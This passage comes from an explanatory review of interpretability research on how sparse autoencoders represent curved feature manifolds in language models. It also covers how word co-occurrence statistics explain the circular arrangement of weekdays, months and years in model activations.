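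In shattering, each latent is active only on its own stretch of the manifold. For example, seven latents might each respond to one day of the week. Dilution is an intermediate case in which a small set of latents is active at each point, and the sets at neighboring points overlap heavily. Twenty latents might together represent the days of the week, with four active on "Monday" and three of those also active on "Tuesday". Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

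Dilution is the hardest of the three arrangements to interpret, because the latents are neither labels for particular days nor a compact set of axes. All three can have a low reconstruction error, so the error does not show which one an autoencoder has learned.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture must occur under certain conditions. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional flat space, some group of k latents spans exactly that space, and the cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k−1) in magnitude. If the autoencoder reconstructs the manifold with a small error, those k latents alone can reconstruct it with an error at most a constant factor larger.

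These conditions are strict. For a circle, k is 2 and the similarity limit is 1/3, so no two latents in the dictionary may be less than about 71 degrees apart. Mistral's dictionary did not meet this requirement, since Engels and colleagues built their clusters from pairs with a similarity above 0.5. The theorem also assumes the right group of latents already exists, and doesn't establish whether training would produce it.

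The proof replaces the autoencoder's encoder with an ideal procedure that picks latents one at a time and can use them in negative amounts. A real autoencoder can't use negative amounts, so it needs the help of the offset to cover a circle with two latents, as in the artificial experiment with two latents. In a language model, every feature shares the same offset, and a circle centred on the origin takes at least three latents. Two latents per circle is therefore a slightly unfair standard, and needing one or two more would mean little.

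### Forty-eight known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues built a dataset from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, for example circles with different radii, and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. They rescaled the shapes to the same typical size so that large ones would not dominate training. Each data point was the sum of one random point from each of four shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise.

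They then trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million of these sums. These autoencoders keep only the K most active latents for each input and have no sparsity penalty. The researchers varied K from 3 to 25.

They had made the data themselves, so they knew exactly what each shape contributed to every sum. For each shape, they selected the few latents whose decoder directions best explained its points, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the shape's variance the selected latents reconstructed. A score near 1 with as many latents as the shape has dimensions would mean that the autoencoder had captured the shape.

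Capture was best at around K = 4. At lower values, unrelated shapes had to share latents. At higher values, many redundant latents were active at each point and each became less specific, an effect called dilution. Allowing more latents to be active improves reconstruction but can make the latents harder to interpret.

The best number of active latents, K = 4, is lower than one would expect. The shapes have 2.6 dimensions on average, counting one for a line segment, so a sum of four shapes has between 10 and 11. Four active latents allow one per shape, which is enough to capture only the segments. This peak must therefore be the best of several incomplete solutions. When the researchers later tried to recover the groups from the latents' activity, the groups were clearest at K between about 8 and 16, which fits the number of dimensions better.

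The benchmark was also easier than a language model in one respect, because it did not require superposition in the sense of fitting more dimensions than the space has. The 48 shapes have 126 dimensions in total, and the space had 128. The shapes still overlapped because their orientations were random. An autoencoder that dilutes shapes under these conditions will probably not do better inside a language model.

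### Curved features in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues next studied the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote or collected texts that differ mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, a person's age or a year, and applied PCA to the activation vectors at the last token. The vectors for 420 prompts about days, which combine each day with various times, formed a circle. Those for about 900 colours formed a bowl, with hue running around it. Those for years formed a helix, and those for temperatures formed a curved line.

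To test whether these shapes affect the model's output, researchers moved an activation vector from one value to the next. For the days, they averaged the vectors for each day and took five to ten evenly spaced steps along the straight line between neighbouring averages. After each step, the model answered "What day is it?" As the vector moved from Wednesday to Thursday, probability shifted smoothly from one name to the other.

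This is good evidence that the model uses these directions to determine the day. It is weaker evidence for a circle, because the steps followed straight lines between the days rather than an arc. The model's output also changes continuously with its activations, so some gradual shift would occur even between two unrelated features.

The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder on this layer, using 500 million tokens of text:

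| Type | How it limits the number of active latents |
|---|---|
| Standard | A penalty on the sum of the activations |
| TopK | A fixed number of active latents for each token |
| BatchTopK | A fixed average number over many tokens |
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each latent |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, with smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones |

The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the researchers analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance of the activation vectors.

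None of the five types of autoencoder captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstructions improved as more latents were allowed to contribute, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above each manifold's dimension. Latents can contribute only positive amounts, so representing each dimension can take up to two of them. This can explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders were diluting the manifolds.

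A single latent for years can be misleading. Many of these latents responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. The label "years ending in 7" would accurately describe one of the last-digit latents but would not reveal the helix.

For the days of the week, the researchers sampled points from the three-dimensional space around the circle and recorded which latent was most active at each one. Different latents covered different days, but the boundaries between them depended on the type of autoencoder rather than on the language model. TopK autoencoders divided the space by angle, while standard ones divided it with straight cuts.

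Individual decoder directions matched poorly across different autoencoders, but the autoencoders gave very similar coordinates when the researchers compared only the activity on one manifold. This is consistent with the findings on artificial circles, where any rotation of the latents would have worked equally well.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

If a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers have to find those latents among tens of thousands. Engels and colleagues compared decoder directions, and found nothing interesting when they tried co-activation. Later that year, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on a larger scale in *The Geometry of Concepts*, which shares three authors with the circles paper.

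Li and colleagues counted how often pairs of latents in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B were active within the same block of 256 tokens. The length of the block matters because a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent may never be active on the same token but can easily both be active in the same paragraph. They used these counts to divide about 16,000 latents into two or three groups. With two groups, one responded mainly to code and mathematics and the other to English text. With three, the English group split into a group for short messages and dialogue and another mainly for scientific papers.

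These groups also tended to occupy different regions of the space of decoder directions. Their agreement with groups based on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations above chance. That rules out coincidence, but with so many latents even a loose relationship can be highly statistically significant. Groups of thousands of latents are also far too coarse to reveal a circle of weekdays.

Bhalla and colleagues returned to the question with a test at the level of single manifolds. They chose three latents each for colours, days and temperature, using prompts with known values. They then scored every pair of these nine latents using five measures of how strongly two latents belong together:

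- the cosine similarity of their decoder directions
- how often one is active when the other is
- the correlation between their activation strengths
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often both are active with how often they would be by chance
- the coupling between them in an Ising model

A good measure should give high scores to the nine pairs from the same manifold and low scores to the other 27. Ising couplings and the rate of conditional co-activation separated the two sets most clearly. Cosine similarity and correlation failed to recover the groups.

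### The Ising model with three latents

Physicists developed the Ising model to describe magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Bhalla and colleagues use it to describe which latents are active together. They record each latent as +1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, ignoring its strength, and assume that a pattern s of active and inactive latents has the probability

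p(s) ∝ exp( the sum of Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ over all pairs + the sum of hᵢ·sᵢ over all latents )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together after accounting for all the other latents, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if neither provides information about the other beyond what the rest provide.

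Taking the other latents into account can reverse the result. In an invented example, one latent is active on any weekday name, one mainly on "Monday" and one mainly on "Tuesday". Out of 1,000 tokens, the general latent is active on 100. The Monday and Tuesday latents are each active on 40 of those 100 and no others, and both are active on four of them.

For two latents, the coupling is a quarter of the natural logarithm of

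(tokens with both × tokens with neither) / (tokens with only the first × tokens with only the second)

| Tokens counted | Both | Only Monday | Only Tuesday | Neither | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 4 | 36 | 36 | 924 | +0.26 |
| The 100 with the general latent active | 4 | 36 | 36 | 24 | −0.65 |

Across all tokens, the Monday and Tuesday latents are active together more often than expected by chance, because both are rare and active only on weekday names. Among weekday names, they are active together on only four tokens, compared with the 16 expected by chance. In an Ising model fitted to all three latents, the general latent accounts for the excess overlap across all tokens, and the coupling between the Monday and Tuesday latents is negative.

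Latents that shatter a manifold exclude one another, so a strong negative coupling can indicate that two latents belong to the same group. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by the size of their couplings and ignore the sign. The signs then suggest how the autoencoder represents the manifold. They are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering and mixed under dilution. On the 48 artificial shapes, this method recovered the groups without labels, even for autoencoders that had not captured the shapes compactly.

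The method has drawbacks. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs to compare, and the method discards activation strengths, which carry much of the information about position on a manifold. Latents can also exclude each other for reasons unrelated to geometry, such as when one responds to Arabic script and another to Python code, which rarely appear together. To filter out such groups, the researchers check whether the activations within a group vary mainly along a few dimensions. They expect this check to be especially necessary under dilution, where mixed couplings blur the groups. They describe their method as a workaround until better autoencoders exist.

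### Why cosine similarity worked in 2024

The failure of cosine similarity is surprising because it had found circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral. Bhalla and colleagues explain that it should fail in general because latents that capture a manifold can be perpendicular, like the axes of a map, and latents that tile it may lie far apart. They argue that which latents belong together depends on when they are active rather than on where they point.

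This is a fair objection to relying on cosine similarity, but the test does not show that the 2024 method would have failed on Llama. Engels and colleagues clustered entire dictionaries, in which chains of close neighbours can connect distant latents. With only three latents per manifold, most of each chain is missing. Of seven latents spaced evenly around a flat circle, any three include a pair with negative cosine similarity.

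The choice of latents may have made this worse. In their other experiments, Bhalla and colleagues selected latents one at a time, picking whichever best explained the variation that the earlier ones had not. A latent that points in nearly the same direction as an earlier one explains little of the remaining variation, so this procedure favours latents that are close to perpendicular. If they chose the nine latents in the same way, cosine similarity was unlikely to group them.

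The models, layers and autoencoders also differed. Co-activation worked well in Llama but revealed nothing interesting in Mistral, where Engels and colleagues used a slightly different formula. Nine latents from one layer are too few to tell which of these differences mattered. The test also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler rate of conditional co-activation, since both separated the groups about equally well.

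The more convincing evidence for the Ising method comes from a search of a whole dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents and recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, all of which they had already studied using labelled texts. They do not list the days of the week among the recovered groups.

It also returned a group of latents that the researchers had not been looking for. These latents respond to uncertainty in scientific writing, and together they form a manifold that represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision. This resembles Engels and colleagues' work on the calendar, except that nobody had an obvious shape in mind beforehand. The evidence for the manifold is a plot, though, and the researchers report no intervention testing whether the model uses it.

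Bhalla and colleagues also compared several ways of plotting a group of latents for days and colours. The continuous shape was clearest when they projected the original activation vectors onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions. Reconstructions from the group alone, which Engels and colleagues had used in the 2024 search, were less faithful. This may be because a reconstruction contains only what the chosen latents encode at each point, while a projection keeps everything in those directions. However, a projection can also include unrelated features that overlap with those directions.

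### Dictionaries of planes and surfaces

All these methods first break a manifold into pieces and then try to reassemble it. An alternative is to use latents that can represent a curved shape directly. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, did this by changing what a latent computes. An ordinary latent takes one weighted sum of the activation vector x. Theirs multiplies two:

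f(x) = (l·x)·(r·x)

where l and r are learned directions. If both are the same direction u, the latent measures (u·x)², the squared amount of x along u. The advantage appears when latents are combined. Adding two ordinary weighted sums only gives a weighted sum along another direction. But if u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

(u·x)² + (v·x)²

is the squared length of x within their plane. It has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin, so one combined latent can respond equally to all seven days. To see which day it is, one projects x onto the plane.

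The autoencoder learns to reconstruct all the products of pairs of entries in x rather than x itself. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, x has 1,024 entries at each layer, so there are about a million products. Dooms and Gauderis rewrote the loss to avoid computing these products individually. Training the basic version took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

To find combinations worth plotting, they passed the latents through a narrower layer, which tends to make the autoencoder group latents that interact. They then combined the ten most strongly connected latents in a candidate group and used the autoencoder's weights to calculate the three most important directions of the result. They used text only in the last step, when they plotted activation vectors along these directions.

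Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates. Most concepts looked linear, with one or a few directions standing out from a cloud of inactive points, but roughly half showed some additional curved structure. In one candidate, the first digits of years formed a circle centred away from the origin. The share with curved structure isn't comparable with the much smaller share of circles among the clusters of Engels and colleagues, because these candidates had already passed a test for interacting latents and "additional structure" is a looser description than a circle in calendar order.

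A later version lets each latent combine several directions from the start. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, present it as an answer to the problem of tiling. They reason that a circle needs one composite latent made from two directions, and a sphere needs one made from three.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. Composite latents reconstructed the products better than single-direction latents at every layer tested, and most composites needed about five dimensions or fewer. Better reconstruction alone is weak evidence of curved features, because a more flexible latent should fit better even without them. In the plots, one composite places the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol according to its context, while another has separate clumps for the tokens in "U.S." The examples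 they discuss include specific years, but no circle of days or months.

Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%, but the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found that the manifolds in ordinary autoencoders were stable but the individual latents were not. Both papers on bilinear autoencoders leave testing whether changing these latents affects the model's output to future work.

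The block-sparse featurizer, which *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies to visual concepts, is closer to an ordinary sparse autoencoder. It groups latents into small blocks and limits the number of active blocks instead of the number of active latents. The limit therefore no longer favours dividing a circle into many short stretches, because two latents in one block can cover the circle together and count the same as one.

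*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) states the method's underlying assumption, which is essentially the multidimensional superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues. In the variant it studies, each block gives the position within its subspace as a vector with a few entries, and only the blocks with the longest vectors stay active. All points on a circle around the origin have vectors of the same length, so one block can activate for a whole circle of colours. Because the vector's entries can be negative, two directions are enough to cover the circle.

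Researchers still have to choose the block size before training, when they don't know the dimensions of the features. A block of two latents can also hold two unrelated one-dimensional features that often occur together, since representing them in one block uses fewer active blocks. An active plane found with this method therefore doesn't prove that a feature is irreducible, and the plane would still have to pass the kind of test that Engels and colleagues designed for their clusters.

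## Evidence from language statistics: why calendars form circles

The best explanation so far for why a model arranges the weekdays in calendar order on their plane is based on the text it learns from. Months close together in the year appear together in text more often than months far apart, and a program that turns these frequencies into vectors puts the months on a circle.

### What superposition leaves open

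Jake Mendel, writing at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in 2024, argued that superposition does not explain the order. He imagined a perfect sparse autoencoder and a list of exactly what each latent meant and when it was active. Superposition requires only that the latents' directions be nearly perpendicular, so if it were the full explanation, anyone with the list could pick random directions and build an equally good copy of the model's activation space.

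Mendel claimed that such a copy would be less useful to the model than the original, because the positions of the directions carry information. The calendar circles were his clearest example. He was more interested in the order of the days than in the similarity of their directions or the small subspace they share. Passing on the full table of decoder directions would make the copy faithful, but Mendel did not accept the table as an explanation, because nobody understands what is in it.

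One reply was that correlations between features already fix the geometry, since the dot products between all pairs of directions determine their arrangement up to rotation or reflection. This is true, but it mostly restates the problem. The 21 pairwise similarities among the seven weekdays describe the ring but don't explain why Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

Another reply was that a circle is the natural way to represent anything that repeats. Moves such as "one day later" and "two days later" form a cyclic group, because seven one-day steps lead back to the same weekday. The basic way to represent these moves linearly is as rotations of a circle, apart from the trivial case of leaving everything in place.

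That explains why there should be a circle, but not the order of the days around it. Seven days can form three different circles. If each day is one seventh of a turn after the previous one, the days appear in calendar order. If each is two sevenths of a turn after the previous one, the order around the circle is Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Steps of three sevenths give a third order. All three circles have the same symmetry, so something else must determine which one appears in the plots.

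### From word counts to word vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the order by how often words appear near each other. They start with word vectors of the word2vec kind, which depend on nothing else. For two words i and j, they define

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − Pᵢ·Pⱼ) / (½·(Pᵢⱼ + Pᵢ·Pⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ measures how often the two words appear near each other, and Pᵢ·Pⱼ is how often they would be expected to by chance. M is zero when the words appear together as often as expected, 0.67 when they do so twice as often, and −0.67 when they do so half as often. Unless the numbers are extreme, M is very close to pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(Pᵢ·Pⱼ).

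Training word vectors is roughly a search for vectors whose dot products match this table, so words that often appear together end up with similar vectors. If the vectors have enough dimensions to match the table exactly, the dot products between month vectors equal the table's entries for pairs of months.

PCA of the month vectors then finds the eigenvectors of that part of the table, after centring. An eigenvector here is a list of twelve numbers, one for each month. Multiplying it by the table only rescales it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A month's coordinate along a principal component is its entry in the corresponding unit-length eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. The plot can therefore be predicted from the eigenvectors and their eigenvalues.

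### Why equal gaps give a circle

Suppose that M depends only on the gap between two months, so that the value for January and February equals the value for November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. The table is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front.

The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves. Write C(d) for the value at a gap of d months, and take the list of numbers cos(2πhj/12) for months j = 0 to 11, where h is a whole number. Multiplying the table by this list gives, for month i,

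the sum of C(d)·cos(2πh(i + d)/12) over d = 0 to 11 = λₕ·cos(2πhi/12)

with λₕ = the sum of C(d)·cos(2πhd/12) over d = 0 to 11

The sine terms cancel because a gap of two months forwards has the same value as a gap of two months backwards. The matching list of sines has the same eigenvalue λₕ, so each cosine and sine pair, called a harmonic, places the months on a circle. The value of h determines how many times the months go round the circle in a year.

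The harmonic with the largest eigenvalue appears first in a PCA plot. Symmetry does not determine which one this is, but the way that co-occurrence falls with the gap does. Karkada and colleagues found that it falls roughly exponentially. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each extra month halves the value:

| Gap in months | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
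| C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The values for longer gaps are slightly above exact halves because January is near April in the same year but also, more distantly, near April of the year before. The eigenvalue for one turn a year is then

λ₁ = 1.00 + 2·(0.50·0.87 + 0.25·0.50 + 0.13·0 − 0.07·0.50 − 0.04·0.87) − 0.03 = 1.95

For a cycle of n words in which each step multiplies the value by q, the formula that Karkada and colleagues derive becomes, up to a constant factor,

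λₕ = (1 − q²) / (1 − 2q·cos(2πh/n) + q²)

With q = 0.5 it gives the following results:

| | Seven days | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of the first harmonic | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| Eigenvalue of the second harmonic | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Share of variance in the first circle | 58% | 43% |
| Share of variance in the second circle | 25% | 22% |
| Radius of the second circle, relative to the first | 0.65 | 0.72 |

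The first harmonic, which has the days or months in calendar order, is the largest in both cases. If each weekday instead appeared mostly with the days two before and two after it, the third harmonic would be the largest, and the order around the ring would be Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. If every pair of different days appeared together equally often, all the harmonics would have the same eigenvalue and no ring would stand out.

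This is a better answer to Mendel than a table of correlations. Twelve months form 66 pairs, but under translation symmetry the pairs have only six different values, one for each gap from one to six months. If the values fall exponentially as the gap grows, a single decay rate determines the relative sizes of all the circles.

### The ring is not flat

The second harmonic is too large to ignore. It completes two cycles a year, so it puts January and July at the same point. When one of its two waves is plotted as a third dimension above the first circle, the curve rises and falls twice on the way round, forming a saddle that Karkada and colleagues compare to a Pringles potato crisp.

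The circles from the 2024 search also bend in a third dimension. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took Mistral's cluster reconstructions for weekdays and months, rescaled every point to length 1 to remove differences in intensity, and plotted three principal components instead of two. Both rings rose and fell along the third component, which the original two-dimensional plots did not show.

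The extra dimensions help keep neighbouring months apart. In the example with halving, January and February have a cosine similarity of 0.87 in the plane of the first circle, but only 0.33 with all the harmonics included. Olah warned about this situation, in which a plot leaves out the part that separates neighbours.

### How well the months fit

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They counted two words as a pair if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight. In the resulting table, the part for the months was close to circulant, and its values closely followed an exponential curve except on the diagonal, where each month is paired with itself. An equal error along the diagonal adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it does not change which harmonic comes first.

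The researchers compared the predicted curve with the word vectors from Wikipedia and with activation vectors that Google's Gemma 2 2B produced for prompts such as "The month of the year is April". In all three, the months formed a ring in calendar order, and the similarities between months had the same pattern. The theory usually predicted the relative sizes of the components correctly, but not their overall size. The researchers also made word vectors for all 365 dates by treating phrases such as "January 1" as single words. These also followed the predicted curves, which is a harder test than putting twelve points in order.

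Modell and colleagues found a similar loop for dates in a different kind of model, an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors. They wanted to know whether distances along the loop mean anything. Suppose that the cosine similarity of two vectors is some smooth function g of the squared distance between the dates, at least for dates close together. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, this gives, for a small distance d between dates,

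squared distance between the vectors ≈ −2·g′(0)·d²

Small steps along the loop are therefore proportional to small steps in time, and adding them up shows that the length of a whole path is proportional to the time it covers. In the OpenAI model, after projection onto the first few components, distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. This argument, which does not use word counts, explains what we can learn from the shape of a loop once similarity depends on distance. Karkada and colleagues explain where that dependence could come from.

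*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the test with months on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, 17 million tokens. The average value for each gap accounted for 87% of the variation between individual pairs of months. The first two eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59, and the next two were 0.88 and 0.76. Exact symmetry would make the two eigenvalues in each pair equal, so real text departs noticeably from it. The months still formed the expected rings, with typical steps of 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, compared with 30 and 60 degrees for perfect rings.

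The word "may", which is also a verb, was a problem in both studies. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components of their word vectors. Storan and colleagues kept only the 3,129 of its 19,115 occurrences that looked like dates. This filtering raised the average cosine similarity between the months' predicted and actual positions from 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months' names.

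The figure of 0.96 adds little to the finding that the table is nearly circulant, because Storan and colleagues computed both sets of positions from the same table, and the prediction replaces each entry with the average for its gap. The evidence about text comes from that finding. The comparison with Gemma matters more for language models, since nobody constructed Gemma's activation vectors from a table of word counts.

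Karkada and colleagues also cite related evidence from Prieto and colleagues (2026), who observed cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia and found that nonlinear autoencoders learned circular representations by approximately performing PCA. Here too, correlations in the text are enough to produce a circle.

### Other symmetries

A circle results from one kind of symmetry, and Storan and colleagues work out the general case. They start with a group, a set of changes such as "shift every month by one" that can be combined and undone. If the word counts stay the same under every change in a group, the word vectors must consist of the group's basic building blocks, called irreducible representations. For calendar shifts, these are cosine and sine pairs. This makes the second reply to Mendel a theorem about word vectors, in which the word counts determine which blocks are largest.

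The new example is harmony in 371 chorales by Bach. The relevant changes move every chord up by the same interval or systematically swap major and minor chords. Averaging over these changes preserved 82% of the variation in how often the 24 major and minor chords appeared near each other, and none of 2,000 random relabellings preserved nearly as much. The leading plane of the chord vectors contained the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory. The same structure appeared in a small transformer for chord sequences.

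The theory also extends to spheres. Other researchers had found that large language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere. In five of seven models, Storan and colleagues found additional components of the kind their theory predicts for a sphere, much as the second harmonic accompanies the first on a circle. They found a weaker version in word counts from four astronomy books, but they had chosen these from 24 books because co-occurrence in them tracked positions in the sky. This result shows that some text contains the pattern, but doesn't establish that the pattern is common in text about astronomy.

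### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from pairs of months appearing together. They set the value for every pair of months in their Wikipedia table to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions from the altered table. The months still formed a ring in the right order, and the similarities between them closely matched the deleted values.

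Many words besides the names of months are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach" and "hurricane". Two months that appear with the same seasonal words can therefore have similar vectors, even if they never appear together.

The researchers describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year that a piece of text is about. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability rises and falls around that peak:

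P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

If the words are otherwise independent at any given time of year, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on the gap between two words' peaks. In an invented example, g is a cosine wave of height 0.8, so a word is 1.8 times as common as usual at its peak and 0.2 times as common half a year later. Two words with the same peak then appear together 1.32 times as often as they would by chance, and two words with opposite peaks 0.68 times as often. Translation symmetry among the months therefore follows from the hidden variable and doesn't have to be assumed.

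Deleting the pairs has little effect because the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, the number of seasonal words, while the pairs of months always occupy 144 entries in the table. Changing those entries therefore matters less as N grows. The argument depends on limiting the number of dimensions, because vectors with enough dimensions to match the whole table could reproduce the zeros as well.

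Karkada and colleagues checked this by building a small table from only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without the pairs of months, and the ring came back. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months were out of order. The success with seasonal words is less surprising because they had chosen those words by how their vectors related to the months in calendar order. However, words picked at random from the whole vocabulary also helped restore the ring, though more slowly. Together with the failure of the number words, this is good evidence that the ring depends on many words besides the month names.

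### Years and the curve that does not close

Years do not repeat, so 1999 has no special connection with 1900. If co-occurrence still depends only on the gap, the table is no longer circulant, because its rows do not wrap round. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for an exponential decline. The components are still waves, but they do not complete a whole number of cycles. With the century running from x = −1 to x = 1, they are

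sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x), sin(k₃x), …

with each cosine shifted so that it averages zero. If σ is the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, the sine waves must satisfy tan k = −σk and the cosine waves tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). Slower waves have larger eigenvalues, so they come first in a PCA plot.

The table below gives solutions of these equations for the years of one century. The two decay distances are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

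| | Decay over 50 years | Decay over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles of the first component from 1900 to 1999 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Cycles of the second component | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Gap between the two ends along the first component, as a share of the curve's width | 90% | 47% |

For months, the two leading components each complete exactly one cycle, so the curve closes. For years, the first two components form a horseshoe. Its ends stay far apart if co-occurrence falls off slowly, but curl towards each other if it falls off quickly, and the curve can then look like a ring with a gap in a flat plot. Later components add faster waves, which appear as ripples in three dimensions.

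The circle of twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 may be a curve of this kind. Karkada and colleagues treat it as one, citing Engels and colleagues' 2024 paper for rippled one-dimensional curves that represent years. Modell and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They plotted the same cluster from GPT-2's layer 7 in three dimensions and describe it as a clear one-dimensional curve that weaves through the space, like a distorted timeline.

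They also measured each point's distance from 1900 along the curve by linking every point to its ten nearest neighbours and finding the shortest path. These distances matched the order of the years almost perfectly, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99. On a closed circle, 1999 would be next to 1900, so the late years would have short distances. The curve is therefore almost certainly open, and only the days and months formed closed circles in the 2024 search.

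The cause that Karkada and colleagues propose for the curve is less certain, because neither paper fits their formula to this cluster and the connection is inferred from the cluster's shape. The spacing of the years also complicates their explanation. Modell and colleagues found that distance along the curve increased unevenly with time. It had a correlation of 0.99 with distance on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. This conflicts with the idea that co-occurrence depends simply on the number of years between two dates, although it might still depend on the gap on a stretched scale. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the ordinary scale had failed, so its exact form deserves some caution.

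In the word vectors that Karkada and colleagues computed from Wikipedia, the curve departed from the ideal in a different way. It had kinks around the two world wars, which many articles discuss.

The open curve is also evidence against the one-dimensional picture, but weaker evidence than a circle, because a single number could keep the years in order. Modell and colleagues suggest that a model might bend the line anyway so that the next layer can pick out a period such as the 1940s. A layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs. If the only input is a year z, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with z. If the vector also contains z², a weighted sum such as 2·z₀·z − z² peaks at a chosen year z₀.

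A linear probe can still recover the year when the line is bent, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this with word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. Adding faster waves reduced the error on the years used to fit the probe.

### Context, later layers and computation

The theorems concern word vectors, which stay the same wherever a word appears. A language model can change a word's representation to suit the context. When Karkada and colleagues gave a language model only the word "May", the month stayed out of place on the ring at every layer. When they added "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer. Word counts can explain why "May" starts in the wrong place, but not how the model corrects its position.

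It is also unclear why a large model's activation vectors should follow counts of word pairs. Karkada and colleagues point to research suggesting that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, and build on them. That is plausible, but the evidence from language models is only that their activations form shapes similar to the predicted ones. The researchers removed the pairs of months from the table used to build word vectors, but did not train a language model on altered text to see whether its circle changed. Storan and colleagues likewise say that applying their theorems to language models rests on an empirical premise. Both papers' calendar tests use months and dates, so the weekday numbers above are predictions that still need checking.

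Word counts also don't show what a model does with a circle. They can explain why GPT-2 has a circle even though it fails at calendar arithmetic, but not why Llama 3.1 8B appears to do that arithmetic by ordinary addition.

The circle for the answer, which Engels and colleagues found in a late layer of Mistral, is even harder to explain with language statistics. It appears at the word "is" rather than at the name of a day, and the day it represents may not be in the prompt. The circular arrangement could still come from the training text, but word counts do not determine which day the model represents on it.

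## How far the discovery was unsupervised

A machine learning method is unsupervised if it learns from data without being given the right answers. Engels and colleagues call their clustering method unsupervised, and their abstract says it can "automatically find" multidimensional features. Later they describe the three calendar clusters in GPT-2 as "manually identified". Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different steps of the search. Whether the discovery as a whole was unsupervised depends on whether the word means that the researchers used no labels, that they didn't expect a particular result, or that nobody had predicted the result earlier.

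### The use of labels

The autoencoder, the clustering algorithm and PCA used no labels identifying which tokens name which day, so every point already had its position by the time a person looked at a plot.

A method that uses labels can produce a circle that is not in the model's representations. Suppose a model represented the weekdays as seven perpendicular vectors of equal length. The seven points would all be equally far apart, and projecting them onto one particular plane would give a regular heptagon in calendar order. For any other order, there would be another plane that gave an equally regular heptagon. A method that uses the weekday labels can select the calendar plane, but PCA doesn't use labels and would not favor that plane over the others.

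The probes that Engels and colleagues fitted to labelled prompts had some of this freedom, but the plane they found by clustering did not. Changing the weekday in that plane still had 78% of the probe's effect on Mistral's answers, which is the best reason to think that the circle was in the activation vectors before anyone looked for it.

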